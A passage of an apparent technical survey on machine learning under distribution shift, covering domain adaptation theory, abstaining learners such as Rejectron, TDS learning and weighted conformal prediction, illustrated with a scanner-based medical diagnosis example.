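Unlabelled inputs from Q are sometimes essential. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe a case with three possible inputs, −1, 0 and 1, whose labels are 1, 0 and 1. All three are equally likely in training, but the test inputs are split equally between two of them, either −1 and 0 or 0 and 1. The developer needs a rule with a single threshold, perhaps because such rules are easy to interpret. One such rule is right on −1 and 0 and another is right on 0 and 1, but none is right on all three. No amount of labelled training data can show which rule to use, but one unlabelled test input other than 0 can.

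Ben-David and Urner also proved that unlabelled inputs can take the place of labelled ones. Redko and colleagues set out the algorithm:

1. Divide the space of inputs into small boxes.
2. Discard every training example whose box contains no test inputs.
3. Choose the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the remaining examples.

This works if the class contains a rule that labels every input from Q correctly, labels do not change within any box that contains inputs from Q, and P is not much sparser than Q in the relevant regions. The number of labelled examples needed then depends on the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning, and not on the number of possible inputs. The number of unlabelled test inputs needed can still grow exponentially with the number of features, but these are often much easier to collect.

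### An adversary who repeats one mistake

As in the scanner example, an adversary who chooses the test inputs can raise the error to 100% by repeatedly sending one input that the model misreads. If the model is very accurate, such an input only takes longer to find. For a model that is wrong on one in a million inputs from P, an adversary who can try random inputs from P and recognize wrong answers needs about a million attempts on average to find a mistake.

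This can happen even if the class contains the true rule, so that λ is zero. The trained rule and the true rule disagree on 0.0001% of inputs from P and on every input from Q, so half the divergence is almost 100%. Any model that makes mistakes can fail in this way, however rare those mistakes are under P.

Showing the learner the test inputs in advance does not solve the problem. Suppose the true rule is known to be a threshold, and the nearest training examples on either side are at 0.41, labelled 1, and 0.42, labelled 0. If the test set is 1,000 copies of 0.415, both labels are consistent with the training data, and the learner gets either every copy right or every copy wrong. Removing duplicates would not help much, because the adversary can spread the test inputs between 0.414 and 0.416 instead.

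A guarantee is possible if the density ratio has a limit. If no input is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, the error under Q is at most B times the error under P (Ben-David, 2012, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*). In the scanner example, B is 20, so the bound is 31.6%. To guarantee an error of at most 1% under Q, the developer would need an error of at most 0.05% under P, which is impossible if the labels are noisier than that. Without a limit on the ratio, a guarantee requires giving the model the option to abstain.

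### What the theorems mean in practice

The impossibility theorems concern the worst-case labels that the assumptions allow, so they do not imply that models usually fail on new inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice. Real labels seldom alternate between neighbouring inputs as they do in case A.

The theorems show that successful adaptation depends on a further assumption beyond covariate shift and similar-looking inputs, such as the existence of a rule in the learner's class that is accurate on both the training and test distributions. A developer usually has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the subject. For medical scans, a radiologist might confirm that the same signs indicate disease on both kinds of machine.

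A model can also have a high bound without failing. The scanner model's error is 12.6%, although its divergence bound is 24.3%. Labels from Q are far more informative than the bound. With 200 randomly chosen scans from the new hospital and their correct diagnoses, the developer could estimate the error to within about 5 percentage points.

### Aligning the features of two domains

Many adaptation methods aim to reduce the divergence by training a network to compute features that have similar distributions under P and Q but still predict the training labels. In a common version, a second network is trained to predict from the features which distribution an input came from, and the first is trained to make those predictions inaccurate. These methods make the error on P and the divergence small, but they do not control λ, which now depends on the features.

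Alignment can work well if the two domains differ only in ways irrelevant to the label. For example, if portable scans differ only in being darker, features that don't depend on brightness make the two kinds of scan look alike without losing information about the disease.

But if the labels have different frequencies under P and Q, perfect alignment guarantees mistakes. In the earlier example, a faint shadow means disease 10.8% of the time under P and 26% of the time under Q. If the features of these scans have the same distribution under P and Q, any classifier that uses them diagnoses disease equally often under both. A classifier that diagnoses disease in 10.8% of the scans could be perfect under P, but would miss disease in at least 15.2% of the scans under Q. If it diagnoses disease at any other rate, its error rates under P and Q still add up to at least 15.2%. *On Learning Invariant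 Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind.

Alignment can also fail when the disease is equally common at both hospitals. Suppose half of the patients at each hospital are diseased, the old hospital uses only fixed machines, and the new one uses only portable machines. A network could give diseased scans from the new hospital the same features as healthy scans from the old one, and vice versa. The features would then have identical distributions at both hospitals and the training error could be zero, but every diagnosis at the new hospital would be wrong. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson et al., 2019) traces such failures partly to features that discard information needed to recover the original input. The correct alignment has the same training error and divergence as the reversed one, so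 the developer needs labels from the new hospital or knowledge of how the machines differ to tell them apart.

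## Guarantees for learners that may abstain

A learner can guarantee few errors under any Q if it may decline to answer. A selective classifier consists of a rule h and a set of inputs on which it uses h to answer. It abstains on all other inputs, and the user can turn to a human expert or a more expensive test. Abstaining on everything avoids all errors, so a useful guarantee must also limit abstentions.

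### Few errors on Q, few abstentions on P

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed such a guarantee under the name PQ learning. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. For every P and Q, and for every true rule in its hypothesis class, it must achieve the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

Pr_P[abstains] + Pr_Q[answers wrongly] ≤ ε

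It may seem odd to limit abstentions on P when the user cares about Q. But no learner can promise few abstentions on Q, because Q may consist entirely of inputs about which the training data provide no information. The limit on P carries over to Q as far as the two distributions overlap:

Pr_Q[abstains] ≤ Pr_P[abstains] + TV(P, Q)

In the scanner example, suppose the classifier abstains on all portable scans, which make up 2% of P and 40% of Q. The total variation distance is 38%, so the inequality holds with equality. The classifier now errs on 0.60 × 1%, or 0.6%, of all scans at the new hospital, down from 12.6%. But the hospital has to diagnose 40% of its scans in some other way, although the classifier would have been right on 70% of those.

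This solution requires an ε of at least 2.6%, because the classifier abstains on 2% of P and answers wrongly on 0.6% of Q. If the developer demands an ε of 1%, the learner cannot abstain on every portable scan and has to learn to read most of them. In general, if no input is more than Λ times as likely under Q as under P, the abstention rate on Q is at most Λ times the rate on P.

The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs as well as the option to abstain. Older selective classifiers decide when to abstain from training data alone, so an adversary who finds one input they misclassify can keep repeating it. Developers often have the test inputs in advance because they process them in batches. Checking the inputs later can also be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from patients with a new disease, which may look normal individually but form a suspicious cluster.

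### Intervals with and without positive examples

Suppose again that each rule in the class labels one interval 1 and everything else 0. The training examples labelled 1 range from 0.30 to 0.60, and the nearest examples labelled 0 are at 0.27 and 0.64. Only the labels between 0.27 and 0.30 and between 0.60 and 0.64 are uncertain. A learner that abstains there makes no errors under any Q. It also rarely abstains on inputs from P, because few of them fall in these two gaps when the training sample is large.

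If every training example has the label 0, the true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. A learner that predicted only when the label was certain would have to abstain on every new input, even if P and Q were identical.

Unlabelled test inputs solve this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test inputs. The learner abstains in every gap that contains more than ten test inputs and predicts 0 elsewhere. The true interval lies inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most ten errors, or 1% of the test set. If the test inputs come from P, the learner abstains on only about 0.6% of them. If an adversary places all 1,000 around 0.415, between two training examples, the learner abstains on all of them.

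### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps.

1. Train a rule h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs. Count only test inputs on which the classifier still answers.
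3. If c and h disagree on at most a share ε of the test set, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Step 2 requires only a routine for empirical risk minimization, which finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on a given dataset. The developer builds a dataset that contains n + 1 copies of each training example with its original label, and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite of h's answer as its label. A mistake on one training example counts for more than mistakes on all n test inputs together. The rule with the fewest mistakes therefore matches every training label and, subject to that, contradicts h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.

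The errors stay low because the true rule is always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on more than ε of the test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

The algorithm rarely abstains on inputs from P because it never abstains on a training example. Each round removes more than ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a small number of rules describes the region where the algorithm abstains. If a region this simple contains none of the n training examples, its probability under P is very likely at most about d/(nε), where d is the VC dimension.

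Lowering ε reduces the errors but increases the abstentions. An ε of about √(d/n) balances the two. The exact value in the theorem is

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier abstains on at most ε* of P and misclassifies at most 2ε* of Q. For intervals, where d is 2, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs limit abstentions to 13% and errors to 26% at 95% confidence. Lowering these limits to 1% and 2% takes about 2.5 million of each. The direct argument for intervals gave much better figures, so the general bound is loose for simple classes.

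A variant called URejectron doesn't use the training labels. It looks for any two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and abstains where they disagree. Developers can combine it with any separately trained classifier, including one with more than two classes. But it has to solve a harder optimization problem, and it may abstain where the training labels would have determined the answer.

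### Why the guarantee needs so much data

Without a shift, the error in the realizable case shrinks roughly like d/n. Under PQ learning it shrinks like √(d/n), so halving the error takes about four times as much data instead of twice. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can do better, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

For example, suppose the learner has a million training examples, and 1,000 rare inputs each have a probability of one in a million under P. Q is uniform over these rare inputs. At most one of them has the label 1, and all other inputs have the label 0. About 370 of the rare inputs never appear in training. If no training example has the label 1, the learner can either abstain on all the unseen rare inputs, which means abstaining on 0.037% of inputs from P, or predict 0 and risk an error rate of 0.1% on Q. Without a shift, predicting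 0 everywhere would risk an error rate of only 0.0001%.

Noisy labels weaken the possible guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both P and Q, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on Q and its abstention rate on P add up to less than √(η/8). To see how a square root can arise, let η be 1%, and take ten regions that each contain 1% of P and 10% of Q. All training labels are 0, but the noise could have falsified every label in one region. A learner that abstains on all ten regions abstains on 10% of P, and one that answers in all of them risks an error of 10% on Q.

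The bounds in Rejectron's guarantee also grow like √η, but with larger constants, and the developer must know η. If η is 2%, the guarantee allows errors on 44% of Q and abstentions on 80% of P even with unlimited data, so it is useful only when the labels are very clean.

The developer can avoid the √(d/n) limit by putting a price on abstention instead of limiting it on P. In Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount α. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses the abstentions that minimize the highest cost any of these rules could imply. The expected cost is at most

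α × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

For a class with a VC dimension of 10 that contains the true rule, 100,000 examples of each kind and an α of 0.1, the 38% distance in the scanner example gives an expected cost of at most 3.8% + 0.4%, or 4.2%. Rejectron's theorem would allow abstentions on up to 9.9% of P and errors on up to 20% of Q. The new bound does not contradict the lower limit for PQ learning, because it is looser when P and Q overlap little. In the rare-inputs example they hardly overlap, so the learner can predict 0 and accept the 0.1% risk.

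### An adversary who sees the trained classifier

Rejectron's guarantee also covers an adversary who knows the training data, the true rule, h and the algorithm. The learner first trains h. The adversary then takes n natural test inputs from P and replaces as many as it likes with any inputs it chooses. The learner decides where to abstain only after this replacement. With high probability, it errs on at most a fraction ε of the altered test set and would abstain on at most a fraction ε of the natural one. The argument for low errors doesn't depend on where the test inputs come from, so it works for any test set.

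The guarantee also holds when an adversary adds correctly labelled training examples, since the true rule still fits all of them. But it limits only the share of errors in the whole test set. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on one particular input can still succeed, and if an omission attack affects 0.1% of inputs, that share may be below any realistic ε.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on handwritten letters. They trained a random forest and a neural network on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters. The two classifiers misread 3.6% and 1.3% of new images of the same kind, respectively. Each of two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lowercase letters. The rest of the first set were capitals. For the rest of the second set, an adversary found one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel in each copy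 by an imperceptible amount.

The simplified method trains a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and abstains on the inputs that look most like test inputs. At a suitable threshold, it abstained on few ordinary letters and made few errors on the inputs it answered in both test sets.

For comparison, the researchers ran SelectiveNet, an existing selective classifier that does not use test inputs. It abstained on 21% of ordinary letters. On the test set with capitals it did well, abstaining on 46% of the images with an error rate of 0.8%. On the adversarial set, it abstained on 24% and had a reported error rate of 76.8%. (This figure presumably covers only the adversarial half, since SelectiveNet read the ordinary letters almost perfectly.)

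The experiment is an easy test for URejectron because thousands of near-copies of eight images are simple to tell apart from training data. An adversary with more varied mistakes would be harder to detect.

### Unequal abstention

A classifier can abstain mostly on people who are underrepresented in the training data. In the scanner example, portable machines are used for patients too ill to leave their beds, so a classifier that abstains on portable scans makes no predictions for the sickest patients.

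Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in some such cases. Their example is software that infers gender from photographs and makes many more mistakes on dark-skinned faces, probably because its developers trained it on light-skinned ones. They recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all. They also worry that the option to abstain gives developers an excuse not to collect representative data.

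### The cost of computation

Rejectron relies on a routine that finds the best rule for any dataset, even one that no rule fits perfectly. Finding that rule is NP-hard for many simple classes of rules, so an efficient algorithm probably does not exist. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a weaker routine, called a reliable agnostic learner, is enough for PQ learning.

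A reliable agnostic learner handles noisy labels and must produce almost no false positives. It may miss positive examples, but hardly more than the best rule in the class that produces no false positives. The learner must also be able to do the same with the roles of positive and negative reversed. In practice, a developer can approximate the guarantee against false positives by giving negative examples a very high weight.

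Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains an ordinary classifier and splits the inputs by whether the classifier outputs 0 or 1. Within each part, it repeatedly trains a reliable learner to recognize test inputs that clearly do not come from P, and it abstains on those inputs. Because the reliable learner avoids false positives, the algorithm rarely abstains on inputs from P.

The split is necessary even in small examples. Suppose the rules are lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test set also contains another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so the learner should abstain on v and −v. But no line through the origin separates one pair from the other. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two points.

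Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any PQ learner yields a reliable learner, so no weaker routine would suffice. PQ learning therefore seems to be harder than ordinary learning without noise or shift but easier than learning with arbitrary noise. For example, parity rules, which check whether an odd number of certain features are present, are PQ-learnable, but learning them from noisy labels appears so hard that some cryptographic systems rely on that difficulty.

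Conjunctions, which require several features to be present at once, are easy to learn without a shift. But an efficient PQ learner for them would give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which are positive if at least one of several conjunctions holds. As of May 2026, researchers had been trying to find an efficient way to learn DNF formulas for decades.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

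In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the learner either accepts the entire test set and guarantees an error of at most ε, or rejects the entire set and makes no predictions. To prevent the learner from always rejecting, the definition requires it to accept with high probability if P and Q are the same. A TDS learner that could not read portable scans would have to reject all scans from the new hospital, including the 60% from fixed machines.

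Adam Klivans and coworkers introduced TDS learning in 2024 to find algorithms that run efficiently without an oracle for empirical risk minimization. They found such algorithms for linear rules and several other classes if the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution or uniformly random bits. Some compare the averages of low-degree polynomials (sums of products of a few features) on the training and test inputs, and accept if the averages match.

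*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) points out that this comparison can reject a test set because of a shift far smaller than ε. The paper's algorithms tolerate shifts of about ε in total variation distance. It also gives the first efficient PQ learners for such training distributions. These learners search for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than it should be under P, and abstain where the square exceeds a threshold chosen so that nearly all the inputs above it are outliers.

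"Efficient" here means that, for any fixed ε, the running time is a fixed power of the number of features N. For linear rules with noisy labels, the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 when ε is 10%. If the labels have no noise and the inputs are normally distributed, the exponent grows only as log(1/ε).

### PQ and TDS learning are equally hard in general

One can easily turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by rejecting the test set if the PQ learner abstains on too much of it. In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved that any TDS learner that works for all training distributions can also be turned into a PQ learner, with only a polynomial increase in computation.

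If the TDS learner accepts, its rule satisfies the PQ guarantee without abstaining. If it rejects, it can be used to distinguish a batch of m test inputs from a batch of m training inputs. If the training inputs in a batch are replaced with test inputs one at a time, the probability of acceptance falls by some constant amount over the m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least that amount divided by m. Fixing the rest of the batch at that point gives a test of whether a single input came from P or Q that is slightly better than guessing.

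The algorithm sends inputs through a long series of such tests, which divides the input space into three kinds of region:

- In regions where the TDS learner accepts, the classifier uses the rule it provides.
- In regions that contain almost only test inputs, the classifier abstains, which costs very little of P.
- In regions that contain almost only training inputs, the classifier can answer anything, because few test inputs fall there.

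Standard boosting, which combines weak tests by repeatedly reweighting the examples, would not work. If the TDS learner accepted after a reweighting, its rule would be accurate on the reweighted test inputs but not necessarily on the original ones.

As a result, TDS learning is hard even for linear rules if the training distribution can be anything. It is at least as hard as learning, without any shift, rules that require many linear conditions to hold at once. Researchers knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for even two such conditions, and cryptographic assumptions imply that none exists for many. An efficient learner that only receives samples therefore probably needs assumptions about the training distribution, such as normality.

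Klivans and colleagues avoided this for linear rules by letting the learner query the label of any input it chooses before it receives the test set. The learner queries random points, flips the sign of each point labelled negative, and averages the results. This gives a vector almost exactly perpendicular to the true boundary, so the learner can label with certainty any input far enough from the estimated boundary. To label the rest, it rescales the remaining training inputs so that a fair share of them are far from the boundary, and repeats the procedure until at most about an ε fraction of P is left.

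The number of queries is polynomial but very large. With 100 features, an ε of 1% and 95% confidence, the stated procedure requires about 1.4 billion labels per round. The queries are also random points, and a radiologist could not diagnose an image made of random pixel values.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

Also in May 2026, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues) presented a faster PQ learner for well-behaved training distributions. The title refers to Chow parameters, which are averages of a classifier's output multiplied by products of features. They are named after C. K. Chow, whose 1957 work on character recognition began the study of classifiers that abstain.

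The algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data with polynomial regression. It then considers the inputs that the classifier labels 1 separately from those it labels 0.

1. In each group, look for a low-degree polynomial that is much larger on average over the remaining test inputs than over the training inputs.
2. If there is one, find a threshold above which test inputs are at least R times as common as training inputs, and abstain on everything in the group above it.
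3. Repeat until no such polynomial is left.

Each removed region contains at least R times as much of Q as of P, so the total abstention on P is at most about 1/R. On the remaining inputs, errors are at most about R times as common under Q as under P. The factor R is necessary because the remaining test inputs need not be distributed like the training inputs. For example, if the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the test inputs from 0 to 1, the learner should answer on every test input, even though positive inputs are twice as common in the test set as in the training set.

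If the best rule is wrong on 0.1% of both P and Q and the developer accepts abstentions on 5% of P, the error on Q is guaranteed to be at most 0.1% + (0.1% + 0.1%)/5%, or 4.1%, plus a small ε.

Earlier PQ learners filtered without regard to the classifier's answers. Their guarantee required every rule in the class to lie between two low-degree polynomials whose squared gap is small on average under P. Because the new method filters each group separately, only the gap itself has to be small on average, and polynomials of much lower degree can achieve this. The table shows the effect on running time for a fixed error and abstention rate.

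| Rules | Training inputs | Earlier methods | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a degree-2 polynomial | Random bits | Exponential in N | Polynomial in N |
| Combinations of a fixed number of linear rules | Log-concave (including normal) | None known | Polynomial in N |
| DNF formulas of size s | Random bits | About N^√s | About N^(log² s) |

For DNF formulas, this nearly matches the best known guarantee for learning without a shift. The gain is mainly theoretical because, ignoring constants, the exponent for a formula of size one million only falls from 1,000 to about 190. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires such polynomials.

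### Guarantees for single predictions

PQ learning limits the share of wrong answers but does not show which answers are right. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023), Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues studied learners that guarantee individual predictions. Their learner considers every rule in the class that fits the training data. If the class contains the true rule and all the rules that fit give an input the same label, that label must be correct. If two of them disagree, either could be the true rule, so no learner could guarantee an answer.

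For linear rules, checking one input is easy. The developer adds the input to the training data with the label 1, then with the label 0 instead, and tests each time whether a flat boundary still separates the classes. If only one label allows this, that label is guaranteed to be correct.

The guarantee holds for any Q, even if P and Q do not overlap, in which case total variation and the divergence bound may be useless. Repeating an input does not help an adversary. But the learner may have to abstain on nearly everything, for example when it is learning intervals and no training example has the label 1.

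Balcan and colleagues use a disagreement coefficient Θ to measure how much of Q the learner must abstain on. The rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of P all agree with one another on at least a share 1 − Θr of Q. If Θ is 5 and there is enough data to bring r down to 1%, the predictions for about 95% of Q are guaranteed. For linear rules, they derive limits on Θ for shifts between various log-concave distributions.

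The method also covers small changes that an adversary makes to an input. For linear rules, the distance from the observed input to the nearest point without a guarantee is a safe radius. If the adversary moved the input by less than this radius, the prediction is also correct for the original input.

If the labels are noisy, the learner has to consider every rule whose training error is below some tolerance. This enlarges the set of rules, so fewer inputs have a guaranteed label.

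### How far this is from deep networks

These guarantees are not yet useful for large neural networks. Such networks have VC dimensions above one million, and even at one million, Rejectron's theorem requires about 20 billion labelled examples, and as many test inputs, to limit abstentions on P to 10%.

A class can also be too flexible. If it can fit any labels on the training and test inputs together, it contains a rule that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with h on every test input. Rejectron would then abstain on the whole test set, even if P and Q were identical. For the same reason, no prediction on a new input would have an individual guarantee. To get useful answers, the developer would have to restrict the class to networks that generalize sensibly, and nobody has described those precisely.

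Computation is another obstacle. Training finds networks that fit the data well, but not provably the best fit. Kalai and Kanade note that methods built on empirical risk minimization have worked with neural networks in practice, but without theoretical guarantees. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to compute individual guarantees efficiently for networks. The fast algorithms for PQ and TDS learning assume training inputs such as normal variables or random bits, which photographs and text do not resemble.

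Some of the ideas are still usable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs may be enough in some applications. Researchers have since built a practical shift test on Rejectron's search for rules that disagree.

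## Prediction sets and shift detectors

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the label is a number, the set is usually an interval. The method gives this guarantee for any model, including a large neural network, because it makes no assumptions about how the model works. Vladimir Vovk and coworkers pioneered the idea in the 1990s.

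### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model estimates the width of a tumour from a scan, and the developer wants an interval that contains the true width 90% of the time. Split conformal prediction, a fast and common version of conformal prediction, builds an interval in four steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data.
2. Run the model on the remaining part, the calibration set, and give each scan a score that measures how far off the prediction was. Here the score is the error in millimetres.
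3. Sort the scores and choose a threshold slightly above the 90% mark. With 999 calibration scans, the threshold is the 900th smallest score.
4. For each new scan, output every width whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 4 mm and the model predicts 20 mm, the interval runs from 16 to 24 mm.

If the new scan comes from the same distribution as the calibration scans, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and test examples is equally likely. A poor model produces wide intervals, but they still contain the true width 90% of the time.

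A shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the interval set by the 4 mm threshold covers the true width on 91% of fixed-machine scans and 41% of portable ones. Under P, coverage is 0.98 × 91% + 0.02 × 41%, or 90%. At the new hospital, it is 0.60 × 91% + 0.40 × 41%, or 71%. An adversary who sends only scans on which the interval misses the true width can reduce coverage to zero.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured a loss of coverage on 1,503 recordings of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Prediction intervals with a 90% coverage target covered 90.2% of ordinary test examples on average, but only 82.2% after the researchers resampled the test set to favour certain inputs.

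### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani and colleagues restored the guarantee by weighting each calibration score by its density ratio. Their method adds up the weights in order of score, starting from the smallest, and sets the threshold at the score where the sum reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new input, whose score the method treats as infinite because the true label is unknown.

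With 1,000 calibration scans, each of the 20 portable scans has a weight of 20 and each of the 980 others has a weight of 0.61. Portable scans therefore make up 400 of the 1,000 units of weight, which matches their share at the new hospital. A new portable scan adds 20 units, so the threshold must cover 918 of the 1,020 units to reach 90%. With only 100 calibration scans, two of them portable, the new scan would make up 20 of 120 units, or 17%. No finite threshold could then reach 90%, so the method would return an interval containing every possible width, which amounts to abstaining.

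In the wing experiment, weighting by the true ratios raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without a shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs. Suppose the new threshold covers 98% of fixed-machine scans and 78% of portable ones. Average coverage at the new hospital is the promised 90%, but the intervals are much less reliable for patients too ill to leave their beds. The developer could calibrate each type of machine separately. However, no method can guarantee the target coverage at every input from a finite sample, as Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) note in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*.

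The guarantee is exact only if the developer knows w. The method also depends on the covariate-shift assumption, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes. With estimated weights, coverage can fall by up to half the average absolute error in the weights under P. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) credits this result to Lei and Candès. In the earlier example, estimated weights gave portable scans 32% of the total weight instead of 40%. The average error there is 0.16, so coverage could be as low as 82%.

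Estimates are least reliable where P and Q barely overlap. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) estimate the weights with kernel mean matching and limit their size. A selective version makes predictions only for test inputs that have a close counterpart in the calibration set. In tests on predicting molecular properties, KMM-CP more than halved the gap between actual and intended coverage compared with existing methods.

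### Coverage with one calibration sample

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. In practice, the developer draws one sample and uses the same threshold for months. Pournaderi points out that even without a shift, coverage falls below the target for about half of all large calibration samples. The shortfall is usually small. With 1,000 calibration examples, it exceeds 3.9 percentage points for at most 5% of samples. Weighting can increase the shortfall, because a few heavily weighted scores can move the threshold a long way.

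Earlier limits on the shortfall under covariate shift depended on the largest weight, which can make them far too pessimistic. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and about 1% of the test population, so the weight w is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. A limit based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. But with a 95% target, the shortfall depends mostly on the average weight of the 5% of test inputs whose prediction sets miss the true label. Even if these include the whole subgroup, it makes up only about a fifth of them, so their average weight is at most 5.2.

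With 10,000 calibration examples, the resulting formula gives a shortfall of at most 1.2 points for 95% of samples, compared with 3.4 points from the formula based on the largest weight. A developer can therefore aim for about 96.2% coverage to be 95% confident of getting at least 95% from the one sample at hand. This calculation assumes that the developer knows the weights.

An even smaller region can cause more trouble. Suppose 1% of test inputs come from a region that contains only one in a million training inputs, so w is about 10,000 there. A calibration set of 10,000 examples usually has none from this region, but if it has one, that example has half of the total weight. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) proposes capping the weights and raising the target coverage to compensate. The true weights always average 1 under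 P. If a cap of 5 lowers the average to 0.99, capping reduces coverage by at most about one percentage point, so aiming for 91% instead of 90% makes up for the loss.

Wang and Goel apply the cap while they estimate the weights, not afterwards. An estimator without a cap tends to exaggerate the ratio where there are many test inputs and few or no training inputs. The number of examples their guarantee requires depends on the cap and on how complicated the estimated ratio can be, but not on how large the true ratio gets. The guarantee also limits how far coverage can exceed the target, so the method cannot succeed by producing uselessly large sets. The cap is hard to choose because a low one makes the sets larger than necessary, a high one makes the estimates unstable, and cross-validation may not find a good compromise.

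*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, November 2026) describes how fast the coverage error shrinks in large samples. With m calibration examples, it shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√m only if the average of w² under P is finite. If very large weights are common enough to make that average infinite, the error shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take eight times as much data instead of four.

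The same paper found that estimated weights can give more stable coverage than the true ones. Suppose 1,000 calibration scans happen to include 25 portable scans instead of the expected 20. With the true weight of 20, the portable scans count for too much. A weight estimated from this sample would be about 16, which restores their share to 40%. The result applies to ratios described by a model with a fixed number of parameters. It concerns variation between samples, so it doesn't protect against a wrong model of the ratio.

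### Sets that allow for a range of shifts

Often the developer has no inputs from Q to estimate weights from. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, construct sets that keep their coverage for every test distribution within a chosen distance of P. One suitable distance is the chi-squared divergence r, which is the average of w² under P minus 1. If a threshold covers a share β of examples under P, its lowest possible coverage within that distance is

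β − √(r β(1 − β))

To guarantee 90% coverage, the developer can choose a higher threshold. For a small shift, with r = 0.02, the threshold must cover 93.5% of examples under P. In the scanner example r is about 7.4, so the threshold must cover 99.87%, and the interval has to be wide enough for all but 13 of every 10,000 calibration errors. By comparison, the weighted threshold that covered 98% of fixed-machine scans and 78% of portable ones covers 97.6% under P. The interval has to be wider here because the developer doesn't know which inputs will become more common. However, the guarantee also holds if the labelling rule changes, as long as the total change stays within the chosen distance.

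Nobody can know the right distance in advance, so Cauchois and colleagues estimate it. They search the calibration data for sizeable regions where coverage is poor, then choose a distance large enough to restore coverage there. They tested this on new versions of two image test sets, which other researchers had collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage on both and were not substantially larger. These shifts were mild, so the increase in size would probably be greater for a change like the one between the two hospitals.

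### Failures on engineering data and language models

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test examples on every dataset. The researchers then created severe shifts. On five datasets, the test inputs lay outside the training range. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete. On the other two, the relationship between inputs and labels changed, such as when an engine developed an unfamiliar fault. Under these shifts, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always give an interval fell to between 40% and 75%.

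The remaining method, a weighted conformal one, abstained on 85% of the test examples because there were too few relevant calibration examples. Poor weight estimates were not the cause, since it abstained just as often when the researchers gave it exact weights. Coverage stayed near the target on most of the examples it answered, but was only 67% on the few older concrete samples among them. When the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the inputs look familiar, the weights do not make the method abstain.

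Coverage can also fail when neither the inputs nor the labels change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification tasks, with a target of 90% coverage. They varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Companies often change both after calibration.

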